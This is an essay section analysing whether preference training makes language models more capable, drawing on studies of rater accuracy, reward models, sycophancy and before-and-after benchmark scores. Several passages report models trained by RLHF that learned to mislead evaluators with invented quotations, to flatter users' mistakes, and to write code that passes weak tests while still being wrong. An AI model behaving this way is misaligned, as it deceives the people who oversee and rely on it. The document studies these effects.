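Whether this shows Hendrycks is wrong depends on what counts as progress towards AGI. A model that solves a problem 80% of the time is much more useful than one that solves it 20% of the time, and it would score higher on most tests of general ability, which usually allow one attempt. If an AGI score measures the best a model can do with careful prompting and repeated sampling, most of that gain disappears. The ten-domain definition of AGI doesn't specify which kind of score to use.

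### What the formula leaves out

The formula describes the optimum that training would reach with unlimited comparisons if it could optimize for each prompt separately. Real training differs in ways that could strengthen or weaken the argument.

A neural network uses the same weights for every task, so changing them to improve one answer changes others too. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that training on one or a few maths problems, with automatic rewards for correct answers, significantly improved models' mathematical reasoning. A single problem contains almost no new knowledge, so the training probably changed habits that the model uses on many problems. This is evidence that gains can carry over within mathematics, and that they may come from drawing out abilities the model already had.

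Shared weights can also do harm. Yue and colleagues found that as reinforcement learning went on, pass@1 on their training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but pass@256 fell. Under the formula, training with a reward that exactly tracks correctness never lowers the chance of solving a problem, so pass@k should not fall for any k. Something the formula omits must therefore have caused the drop. Perhaps training on some problems made the model's answers to others worse.

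These runs also show how far real training can be from the optimum. They had no drift penalty, which amounts to an infinite λ, so the ideal model would always solve any problem that it could solve at all. But on held-out problems from the same collection, the trained models' first-try success rate was more than 40 points below the base model's success rate with 256 tries.

One likely reason is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers the model writes during training. If the model writes 16 answers each time it is given a prompt, a one-in-a-million answer will appear on average once every 62,500 times the prompt is used. Raters don't see that answer before then, so the reward model can give it a high score only by generalising from other answers.

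Repeated rounds of training can bring such answers within reach. Casper and colleagues note that developers usually run RLHF in several rounds, with raters able to compare the latest model's outputs in each. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that k rounds with the same reward, each penalising drift only from the previous round's model, have the same optimum as one round with λ multiplied by k. Five rounds at λ = 2 would multiply the weight of the one-in-a-million answer by 16 five times, raising its probability to 51%. In the paper's experiments, resetting the reference model in this way raised the true reward more than weakening the penalty did, which the formula cannot explain.

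Rewards can also guide a model towards an answer it has never written. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a small model on a family of puzzles in a programming language they had made up. The model initially solved none of them, even with 128 tries per puzzle. Rewarding only complete solutions achieved nothing, since there were none to reward. So they first gave partial credit for the share of tests each program passed, and then switched to rewarding complete solutions. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then rose sharply to almost 100%, which for practical purposes was a new ability.

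Sun and colleagues used automatic tests to give partial credit, but preferences can give it too. If raters comparing two failed proofs can recognise which has more correct steps, rather than picking the tidier one, each comparison rewards progress towards a correct proof. Several rounds might then lead the model to a proof it could not have found at the start. This is probably the best argument that preference training makes models smarter, and nothing in the mathematics rules out that effect. But it requires raters who can tell a nearly correct proof from a hopeless one, which is harder than checking a finished program.

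### Comparing equally competent answers

Suppose developers choose pairs of equally competent answers. In one pair, both median functions work, but one comes with a friendly explanation and the other with a sneer. In another, both functions are broken in the same way and differ only in tone. How would training on these pairs affect the model's competence?

The covariance depends only on the average reward at each level of competence:

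Cov(c, r) = Cov(c, E[r | c])

Matched pairs provide no evidence about how the average rewards of working and broken functions differ. Only the difference in reward within a pair affects how well the rewards fit the raters' choices, so adding five points to every working function, friendly or sneering, would fit them equally well. Shapira and colleagues make the same point about flattery, where only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can shift reward from one kind to the other. If nothing else makes the averages differ, working and broken functions have the same average reward, and training does not directly favour competence.

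Preference training can still change competence indirectly, even though no rater compared working functions with broken ones. The reward model is a neural network that has to score both, and if friendly explanations happen to come more often with working code, rewarding friendliness will also raise the share of code that works. Under strong optimisation, competence can also change when right and wrong answers have the same average reward. Suppose every right answer has a reward of 0, while half the wrong answers have +1 and half −1. The exponential weights favour the wrong answers that score +1, so a model that started at 20% success would fall to about 14% at λ = 1. Matching the pairs therefore removes the direct incentive but doesn't guarantee that competence stays the same.

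Developers who wanted a firmer guarantee could change the reward instead. Shapira and colleagues show that the smallest correction that stops training from making a model more sycophantic is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a user's mistake. Their proof works for any property an answer either has or lacks, including being correct. In the worked example, subtracting ln 4 from the reward for every right answer would keep the success rate at 20% however strong the optimisation, while training could still change the model's tone. Hardly any developer would want this, and it requires a reliable way to recognise right answers, but it means that a model can in principle learn from preferences without becoming more competent.

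### What the argument needs

The mathematics makes the argument's conditions more specific. The model must sometimes do better and sometimes worse on the same prompt, so that there are answers of differing competence to compare. Raters must be able to tell the difference, and must reward competence more than competing qualities such as confidence or length, even as training makes polished mistakes more common. Whether the gains carry over to tasks that nobody compared depends on how networks share what they learn, which the formula does not cover.

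These conditions can hold better for some tasks than for others. If raters can recognise working code but not a sound research plan, the same training would improve a model's programming but only make its plans more persuasive.

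## Do people prefer the more competent answer?

Preference training raises competence only if raters notice which answer is better and choose it. Hendrycks treats this as obvious in his premise that humans prefer smarter models. Experiments mostly support the premise when raters can easily check an answer. When they can't, they rely on other signs of quality, such as a confident tone or neat formatting, which a model can produce even when its answer is wrong.

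### How accurate are raters?

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 crowdworkers check 1,918 sentences that Google's Gemini had written in reply to users. The workers could search the web and spent a little over two minutes on each sentence. Their individual verdicts matched reference labels from high-quality raters 75% of the time, and the majority verdict on each sentence matched 81% of the time. In a later round, after the pool of workers had had more practice, individual verdicts matched 83% of the time.

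People are less accurate on harder material. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) gave people three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, with a model's argument for one of them. They were wrong 41 to 43% of the time even before the model had any preference training, compared with 50% for random guessing. Engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and were wrong 31% of the time even though they could run it. In both studies people judged one model answer at a time, whereas preference raters compare two, which may be easier.

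Many of the conversations people have with chatbots contain little that can be fact-checked. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) includes a fact-check of 50 real conversations, most of which were about recommendations, feelings, politics or morals. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user, who had asked about the safety of Covid vaccines, dismissed the factually correct replies as propaganda. The sample is far too small to give a rate, but it suggests that in much preference data there is no clear fact about which answer is more competent.

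People are also inconsistent. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated some of their comparisons three days later without seeing their first choices, and made the same choice in 68% of 75 cases. We would expect that rate from someone who has a settled preference on each pair but follows it only 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. This random inconsistency does limited damage to the premise. It shrinks the gap in reward between good and bad answers but leaves the better answer ahead, and developers can compensate by optimising harder. Bias does more damage because it can put the worse answer ahead.

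### What reward models learn from votes

The best evidence for the premise comes from reward models rather than raters. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, trained reward models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. In each pair, the preferred answer was simply the one with more net votes. They then tested the models on three kinds of pair from elsewhere:

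- "objective" pairs, with one correct and one incorrect answer to a question in maths, science, coding or instruction-following
- "adversarial" pairs, in which the worse answer reads well but is off the point or contains a planted error
- "subjective" pairs, which record what people or GPT-4 happened to prefer

Many of the objective pairs and some of the human votes came from a benchmark that Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built for *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*.

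On adversarial pairs, models of every size improved steadily with more training data. On objective pairs, the smallest model made no gains that generalized. The 7-billion-parameter model improved a little on some tests and got worse on harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of them. On subjective pairs, more data didn't help models of any size.

The largest model got better at recognising correct answers by learning to predict votes, without being told which answers were correct, so the votes must have favoured correct answers often enough for it to learn from them. This learning also generalised across subjects. A 7-billion-parameter model trained only on votes from the mathematics board did about as well on general tests as one trained on votes from every board. The argument in "Alignment as AGI" depends on this kind of generalisation, although here it occurred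 in a model that judges answers rather than one that writes them.

Two things limit what this shows about people in general. Stack Exchange is a professional forum, and its voters often know the subject. On one benchmark, a reward model trained on Stack Exchange votes chose correctly in 73% of pairs, compared with 61% for one trained on the same number of Reddit votes. A large network has also learned a lot of science and mathematics before it is trained on any votes, so the votes may mainly have taught it to apply that knowledge when judging answers.

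Even a large reward model is unreliable on hard questions. After further training on 800,000 preference pairs, the 72-billion-parameter model identified the correct answer in 83% of pairs on a set of maths problems but only 64% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Wang and colleagues also found that reward models use length as a shortcut. Early in training, their model was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose slowly on the pairs where the shorter answer had won and held steady on the others. At every stage they measured, the model's choices followed length more closely than the voters' did. Some of the preference for long answers that people attribute to raters therefore comes from undertrained reward models, and larger reward models show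 less of this preference.

### Confident and agreeable mistakes

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score answers from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group to mark specific errors in the same answers. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most. Factual errors also lowered it, but much less.

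The researchers then instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously, and annotated errors in a sample of the answers themselves to estimate the true error rate. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in both kinds of answer, but missed more in the assertive ones. Across all the answers, assertiveness correlated with perceived quality at 0.68. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings, since better answers may also sound surer. Answers in more complex language contained fewer factual errors by the researchers' own count, so style was sometimes a useful guide to accuracy. The models date from 2023 or earlier, and today's make different mistakes, but nothing about newer models would make a confident tone less persuasive.

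Flattery raises a similar problem. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, using GPT-4 to label each pair on 23 features. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer a rater had chosen. Truthfulness also predicted the choice, and no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about six percentage points.

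Sharma and colleagues also wrote prompts around 266 popular misconceptions and compared answers that endorsed the mistake with answers that corrected it. The reward model behind Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023, scored the flattering answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the flattering answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the flattering answer scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without web access also tended to choose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The flattering answers were unusually persuasive because the researchers had used another reward model to select the best of 4,096 attempts. The experiment is therefore better evidence about what strong optimisation could exploit than about the answers raters normally see.

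A larger study from Meta suggests that the bias in ordinary preference data is weaker than this. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user who is right is simply helpful. They had a language model grade answers in three public datasets on how much each agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. They then took the share of comparisons in which the chosen answer agreed more with the user and subtracted the share in which it agreed less.

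| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena voters | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user equally. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right, as we would expect if the premise is true. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where voters favoured agreement most strongly on moral claims that were wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even a preference for agreeing with users who are right could teach a model to agree whether or not the user is right.

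This doesn't contradict Shapira and colleagues' finding that public reward models often favour agreement with a user's mistake. They measured how reward models score answers written specifically to agree with the mistake or correct it, while most real comparisons contain no such contrast. They also found that picking the highest-scoring of many answers made the result more sycophantic on questions where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the rest.

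### Users as raters

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. Those clicks came from users rating replies to their own messages, whereas Sharma's crowdworkers judged replies to somebody else's misconception. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who write the prompt themselves will reward agreement more, because they may share the mistake in it. Chatbot Arena's high figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture, since its voters also judge replies to their own prompts. But the three datasets differ in many other ways, and nobody has yet isolated the effect of who wrote the prompt.

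The other well-known case from 2025 concerns Chatbot Arena itself. As *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains, visitors to the site write a prompt, see answers from two models side by side, and vote for one, a tie or neither. The models' names are hidden until after the vote, and the votes feed a public leaderboard. When Meta announced its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it cited a second-place ranking on that leaderboard. The ranked model was an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation, not the version Meta had released for download. The site's operators said Meta should have made this clearer. When they added the released version, it ranked far lower. Conversational style may not explain the whole gap, since the two versions could also have differed in ability.

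The site already had a way to adjust for manner, called style control. It extends the Bradley–Terry formula so that the predicted chance of model A beating model B depends on both the gap in their ratings and differences in style, such as which answer is longer or uses more headings. Fitting the ratings and style effects together estimates how each model would do if the answers looked alike. Rankings changed under style control, but the researchers who introduced it couldn't establish whether style was a bias or a real sign of quality.

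*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) extended the method to 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government site that works in much the same way. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 19% better odds of winning, enough to raise a 50% chance to 54%. Accounting for length and vocabulary as well reduced the figure to 11%. Adjusting for formatting left the ranking of 116 models mostly unchanged, but Mistral Large, which uses a lot of formatting, dropped from 3rd to 24th. On the site's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

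There is little evidence that adjusting the rankings for formatting makes them better reflect competence. Zilinskas and colleagues compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks, and the adjustment did not bring the French ranking closer to any of them. If stronger models also lay out their answers more clearly, the adjustment removes some information about quality along with the bias. Only an experiment that changed the formatting and kept the content fixed could separate the two effects.

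### Can training teach models to mislead raters?

In all these studies, raters judged answers from models that had not been trained to win their approval. To test the effect of such training, Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train small models on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing programs, and had people judge answers from before and after RLHF.

For the questions, they used two reward models, one built from human judgements of arguments and one from Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human ratings to build one for the programs. Instead, they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests available, because their evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests.

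| Task and reward | Judgements wrong, before → after | Wrong answers approved, before → after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions, reward from judged arguments | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, reward from Arena votes | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

People approved of the trained models' answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but the answers were hardly more correct. The question-answering models learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and statistics. The programs that models wrote became harder to read, and some wrong ones passed every test the evaluators thought to write.

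In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found a simpler explanation for much of this. The training setup had cut the passages so short that in roughly 86 to 88% of cases the model could not have worked out the answer. The reward model never saw the passages. Neither had a way to learn correctness, so training could only teach persuasion. The setup also truncated about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task.

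Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Arena-votes version with the full passages and a newer base model, which had room to reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model but cut the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They ran no human study and did not retest the other two setups, so their work does not refute the effect on evaluators for programs. They also accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

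The corrected run supports "Alignment as AGI" more than the original did. A reward model trained on ordinary votes made a model's answers more accurate once the reward model had access to the evidence. Without the evidence, it could reward only how an argument sounded. The premise seems to depend less on what raters want than on what information is available to them and to the reward models that stand in for them.

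### When tasks outgrow the raters

This gives a reason to expect the premise to weaken as models improve and take on work, such as research plans, whose faults may not show for years. The evidence above already shows this on a small scale. Crowdworkers chose the truth less reliably on harder misconceptions, and reward models did worse on graduate science than on maths. As the remaining differences in competence get harder to see, a larger share of what raters reward will be something other than competence.

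Developers can change raters, though, and trained annotators seem less easily swayed by how an answer looks. When Wang and colleagues adjusted for style, their reward models' results changed considerably on Chatbot Arena votes and on GPT-4's judgements, but hardly at all on HelpSteer2, whose annotators follow written guidelines.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that people working with language models produced labels that matched a human-verified set better than labels from people alone, especially on objective questions. The best method reached 93% agreement on objective pairs and 84% on subjective ones.

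Jain and colleagues found that such help has to be designed with care. Their AI fact-checker was right 88% of the time, well above the crowdworkers, but it was less accurate than they were on the 280 sentences where it was least confident. Accuracy rose to 89% when the AI decided the cases where it was confident and people decided the rest, and to 91% when people saw the evidence the AI had found but not its verdict. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they tended to repeat its mistakes. After the workers had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

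The third remedy is to replace raters with a program wherever one can check the answer, as developers now do for much of mathematics and coding. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for answers that were correct instead of answers that looked correct, the models became more accurate, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This method ties training to competence but no longer uses human preferences, so it helps the argument about AGI more than the argument about preference alignment.

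Better supervision therefore makes Hendrycks's argument stronger. Training raises competence to the extent that more competent answers earn more reward, and more accurate raters strengthen that link. Suppose that people comparing a right answer with a wrong one were as accurate as Jain's workers were on single sentences. The model from the earlier worked example starts out solving a problem 20% of the time. One unit of optimisation would raise its success rate to 43% with raters who are right 75% of the time, and to 72% with the 91% accuracy that people and AI achieved together.

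The obvious way to stop models from flattering and misleading people is to have raters check facts properly and not be swayed by a confident tone. This would also make preference data a better guide to competence. Anyone who accepts that safety research must not make models smarter would have to count that improvement in the ratings as a drawback.

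## Has preference training made models more capable in experiments?

To find out whether preference training makes a model more capable, researchers have to test the same model before and after that training. Some of these experiments have found gains, some losses, and some almost no change. In the open models of 2024 and 2025, average scores usually rose by a few points, with some of the largest gains in mathematics and on tests that measure preference. Most of these gains seem to come from better use of abilities the models already had, though a few results are hard to explain that way.

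### Early results

In 2022, OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. They preferred the smaller model because it had learned to do what users asked, not because it had caught up with GPT-3 in knowledge. InstructGPT's scores on some standard tests fell, a loss that researchers call an alignment tax.

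Anthropic trained helpful and harmless assistants in several sizes the same year. After this training, the small models did somewhat worse on standard tests, but the large ones did better. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 found that RLHF barely changed the model's average score on a set of exams. Exams mostly test knowledge and reasoning that a model picks up in pretraining, so training on comparisons between chat answers probably added little.

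### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The GPT-4 result fits the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA*, a paper published the same year. According to the hypothesis, as quoted in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learned almost entirely during pre-training", and alignment only teaches it which format to use when responding to users. The evidence was that Meta's LLaMA became a good assistant after fine-tuning on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. People judged the fine-tuned model's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, according to an expert's summary reproduced in *OpenScholar* (2024).

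That figure depends on human raters, who may not notice which answer is more competent. The 1,000 examples were also demonstrations for the model to imitate, so the experiment didn't involve preference training. Still, so few examples can't have contained much knowledge. *LIMO* (2025) later extended the idea to difficult reasoning and also found that very little fine-tuning data was enough, provided that pretraining had covered the subject thoroughly and the model had room to reason at length.

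Critics reply that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more training, when it should level off after a little if the ability were already there. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) also examines whether post-training can teach a model facts from after its pretraining ended and get it to use them. Both sides could be right, because the hypothesis does not define "capabilities". A model might learn most of its algebra in pretraining and still need hundreds of thousands of post-training examples before it solves equations reliably.

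### Two open recipes, stage by stage

The most detailed before-and-after scores come from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' results after each stage of post-training. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while *Olmo 3* (2025) starts from models the institute pretrained itself. Both use supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, so comparing scores before and after DPO isolates the effect of preference training.

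People ranked few if any of the answers. For Tülu 3, GPT-4o scored answers written by many models. For Olmo 3, the developers mostly paired an answer from a large model, Qwen3 32B, with one from a tiny model in the same family and assumed the large model's was better. These pairs differ in competence by design, so they are a good test of whether training on such differences makes a model smarter, but they don't show whether training on people's own choices would have the same effect.

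| Test | Tülu 3 8B | Tülu 3 405B | Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B | Olmo 3 Think 32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 | 84.4 → 86.6 | 79.0 → 81.9 | 85.3 → 85.2 |
| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 | 55.7 → 55.4 | 23.7 → 28.5 | 33.1 → 37.0 |
| Reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 69.7 → 68.7 | 88.0 → 88.8 | 69.0 → 82.1 | 88.8 → 89.1 |
| Competition maths (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 | 74.4 → 86.6 | 95.6 → 95.9 |
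| Checkable instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 | 82.4 → 85.0 | 87.7 → 87.3 | 83.9 → 80.6 |
| Preferred by an AI judge (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 | 30.4 → 49.8 | 42.2 → 69.7 | 69.1 → 78.6 |
| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 | 87.7 → 85.5 | 92.1 → 88.9 | 64.8 → 65.3 |

The only test on which all four models improved is AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges which of two answers is better. DPO trains models for something very close to this, and including AlpacaEval 2 can distort an average. Tülu 3 405B's average excluding safety rose by 2.7 points, but by only 0.6 without AlpacaEval 2. On the eight other capability tests given to all three Tülu 3 models, the average gain was 3.0 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, about 2 for the 70-billion one and 0.6 for the largest. The gains shrank as model size increased, the reverse of the pattern Anthropic saw in 2022, perhaps because the largest model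 was already close to full marks on several tests.

The Olmo 3.1 Instruct model's gains look far more impressive, but DPO probably recovered part of an ability the model had lost. Its score on the 2025 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, rose from 8.2 to 23.3 with DPO and then to 57.9 with verifiable rewards. The developers had built it by retraining an early checkpoint of the Think model, which writes out long reasoning before it answers. That checkpoint scored 66.2, and retraining it to reply quickly had suppressed most of its mathematical ability. DPO also tends to lengthen answers, which the developers say helps on reasoning tasks.

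The Think model is a better test because it was already reasoning at length. DPO raised its score on the same competition from 66.2 to 70.7 and on a set of programming problems from 75.8 to 81.9, but did not raise its MMLU score. In a comparison on the smaller Think model, with one run per method, DPO raised the average over ten tests from 70.1 to 72.7, verifiable rewards alone raised it to 71.9, and using both raised it to 74.1. On these tests, learning from ranked pairs was at least as useful as learning from automatic checks.

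The developers had expected this result. *Olmo 3* notes that earlier work treated preference training mainly as a way to fit models to human values, and proposes to "rethink" it as a source of capability. This resembles what Hendrycks says alignment research has become, although these developers openly state the aim of improving capability.

The developers also compared three sets of preference data. The first, from an older recipe, raised a development model's average from 51.9 to 55.5. For the second, they used better models to write the answers and a better judge to rank them, and the average was 55.4. They suspected that both answers in each pair were now too good, leaving little contrast. For the third, they made sure that weak models contributed answers and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, and the average rose to 57.4. The model improved when the rejected answers got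 worse, as we would expect if it learns from the difference in competence between the two answers.

Although DPO could raise a model's mathematics scores, it mostly lowered safety scores, which combine refusing harmful requests with resisting jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). Safety fell by between 2 and 6 points in all three sizes of Tülu 3 and also fell in Olmo 3.1 Instruct 32B, though it rose slightly in the Think model. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 agreed sycophantically with users more than twice as often after DPO, although the preference pairs were not designed to teach flattery. Later training with verifiable rewards did not undo this increase.

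### Learning from two weak answers

Olmo 3's method of pairing large and small models came from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025), which is the closest thing to a direct test of the central step in "Alignment as AGI". The researchers asked whether a model can improve by learning to prefer a poor answer to a worse one, even when imitating the better answer would harm it. If it can, it must be learning from the difference in quality, since neither answer is good enough to copy.

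They began with something easy to count. A small Llama model wrote an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. The researchers trained copies of it in different ways and counted again:

| Training | Headings per answer |
| --- | --- |
| None | 5.9 |
| Imitate answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| Prefer 3 headings to 2 | 81.1 |
| Prefer 2 headings to 3 | 1.1 |
| Prefer one answer with 3 headings to another with 3 | 6.1 |

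Imitation moved the model towards using three headings. Preference training taught it that more headings are better, and because no pair indicated a limit, it ended up turning nearly every word into a heading. The last row is also a small test of matched pairs, in which both answers had the same number of headings and the number the model used hardly changed.

Geng and colleagues tested preferences about general quality by training Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of a related 3-billion-parameter model. Nothing in the data was better than what the model could already write, yet its average score on eight tests rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Training it to imitate its own answers lowered the average to 62.7, and training it to prefer the smaller model's answers lowered it to 63.2. The 0.4-point gain is small, but it is harder to attribute to a general benefit of DPO because reversing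 the preference lowered the score.

In the main experiment, which was much larger, the researchers took Tülu 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning and replaced its preference data with about 265,000 pairs of answers. In each pair, the preferred answer came from Qwen 2.5 3B and the rejected one from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The model's average score on eleven tests rose from 57.2 to 63.4. The original data, which had relied on much larger models and GPT-4o's judgements, raised it to 63.0.

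Only some abilities improved. The student's score rose from 31.2 to 42.6 on MATH and from 46.8 to 57.7 on a test of truthfulness, but its BigBenchHard score barely changed and one of its two coding scores fell. The "weak" teacher, Qwen 2.5 3B, was about as good as the student on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH, about twice the student's initial score, so the MATH gain could be ordinary learning from a better teacher.

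The version with Llama models is a cleaner test because the student started above both teachers on school maths problems and on MMLU, so copying a better teacher can't explain its gains there. On the maths problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7 and Llama 3.2 1B scored 44.4. The student went from 76.0 to 81.5 by learning to prefer the 3B model's answers to the 1B model's. Its MMLU score also rose.

### Why two weak teachers can help

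Geng and colleagues prove that this can work in a simple setting, where a model only has to sort points into two classes. Each model is a direction in a space with many dimensions, and the correct classification corresponds to some unknown direction θ*. A model's strength is the cosine of its angle to θ*, written α, and its error rate is arccos(α)/π. When the student learns to prefer the stronger teacher's labels to the weaker one's, its average movement is proportional to

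θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c is the direction of the stronger teacher and θ_r that of the weaker one, both scaled to length 1. The two teachers' influences cancel wherever they agree, so the student learns only from their disagreements. The part of this movement that points towards θ* has size α_c − α_r, which is positive however bad both teachers are. The rest comes from the teachers' mistakes. In a space with many dimensions, these have almost nothing in common with the student's own, so at first they do little harm.

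With α₀ for the student's strength, training initially helps if

(α_c − α_r)(1 − α₀²) > α₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the errors in θ_c − θ_r)

Suppose the student is right 80% of the time and the two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time. In a space with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such pairs can improve the student.

The theorem is more informative about the direction of the change than about its size. If the three models' errors are completely unrelated, the same geometry limits this student's accuracy to about 80.2%. If training continues indefinitely, the student ends up pointing along θ_c − θ_r and is right only about 57% of the time, worse than either teacher. Olmo 3's developers saw something similar in practice. Scores on AlpacaEval and on a set of logic puzzles stopped improving after about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, and more training hurt performance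 on some tasks.

Gains of five points in real language models therefore need further explanation, and the pairs suggest one. Geng and colleagues read a sample and found that the larger model was sometimes right where the smaller was wrong, but also that it gave more detail and wrote out its reasoning where the smaller gave only an answer. A student model that learns to write out its reasoning more often will do better at maths even if it has learned no new maths. The experiment can't separate this effect from new ability, because the researchers didn't compare how many problems the model could solve before and after training when given many attempts at each.

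The result is relevant to the argument that alignment is AGI research because it is good evidence that comparing better and worse answers can improve a model on a range of tests, even if the labels are noisy. Labelling the larger model's answer as the better one matched GPT-4o's judgement on 80.5% of pairs, and relabelling the data with GPT-4o's choices made little difference to the average score. The size of the difference in quality between the answers mattered more. Across 21 datasets built from Qwen models, the gains grew with this difference until it reached about 0.55 on a five-point scale, and then levelled off. But training the student to prefer a 72-billion-parameter model's answers to those of the 32- or 14-billion-parameter one made it worse, perhaps because the training made answers that were much better than the student's own less likely.

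Preferring the more capable model's answers did not make the student safer. The student trained on the two Qwen models refused harmful requests as often as before, but its score for resisting jailbreaks fell from 90.1 to 74.7. This is probably because Qwen 2.5 3B, which supplied the "better" answers, is easier to jailbreak than the smaller Qwen model, and the student learned to be less safe from those answers.

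### Does reinforcement learning add new ability?

Researchers have studied whether training adds new ability or draws out existing ability most closely for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Yue and colleagues started the current dispute in 2025 by comparing base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on automatically checked maths problems. They ran similar comparisons for coding and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of maths problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

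On AIME 2024, a base model could solve almost every problem that the same model could solve after reinforcement learning. The trained model's solutions were among those the base model was most likely to produce, although the researchers checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained on solutions written by a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, did better than its base model at any number of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning helps models find good answers more efficiently but, as currently practised, doesn't teach them new reasoning. They left open whether far more training would change this.

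NVIDIA's *ProRL* (2025), an early reply, argued that it does when training runs much longer. *Olmo 3* also reported that reinforcement learning on its 7-billion-parameter base model raised the share of AIME problems solved within 32 attempts. Rewarding answers at random produced no gain, which suggests that the model hadn't simply memorised the test. But 32 attempts are too few to settle the question, because in several of Yue's comparisons the base model overtook the trained one only with more attempts than that.

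*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) finds that a fair number of the problems a base model failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training. It attributes the overall decline in problems solved to continued training on problems the model already solves. When the researchers trained only on problems where none of eight attempts had succeeded, the model solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did, but it could solve fewer when they used easier problems. The total can therefore fall even when a model learns to solve some hard problems, because it loses the ability to solve others.

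Other researchers look for new skills in combinations of old ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training a model on steps it can already manage lets it build chains of reasoning that it could not produce before. A model that gets each step of a ten-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a thousand attempts. If it gets each step right 90% of the time, it will succeed about one time in three. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) accepts that models may learn to combine skills in this way, but says it is unclear how far they can learn completely new ones.

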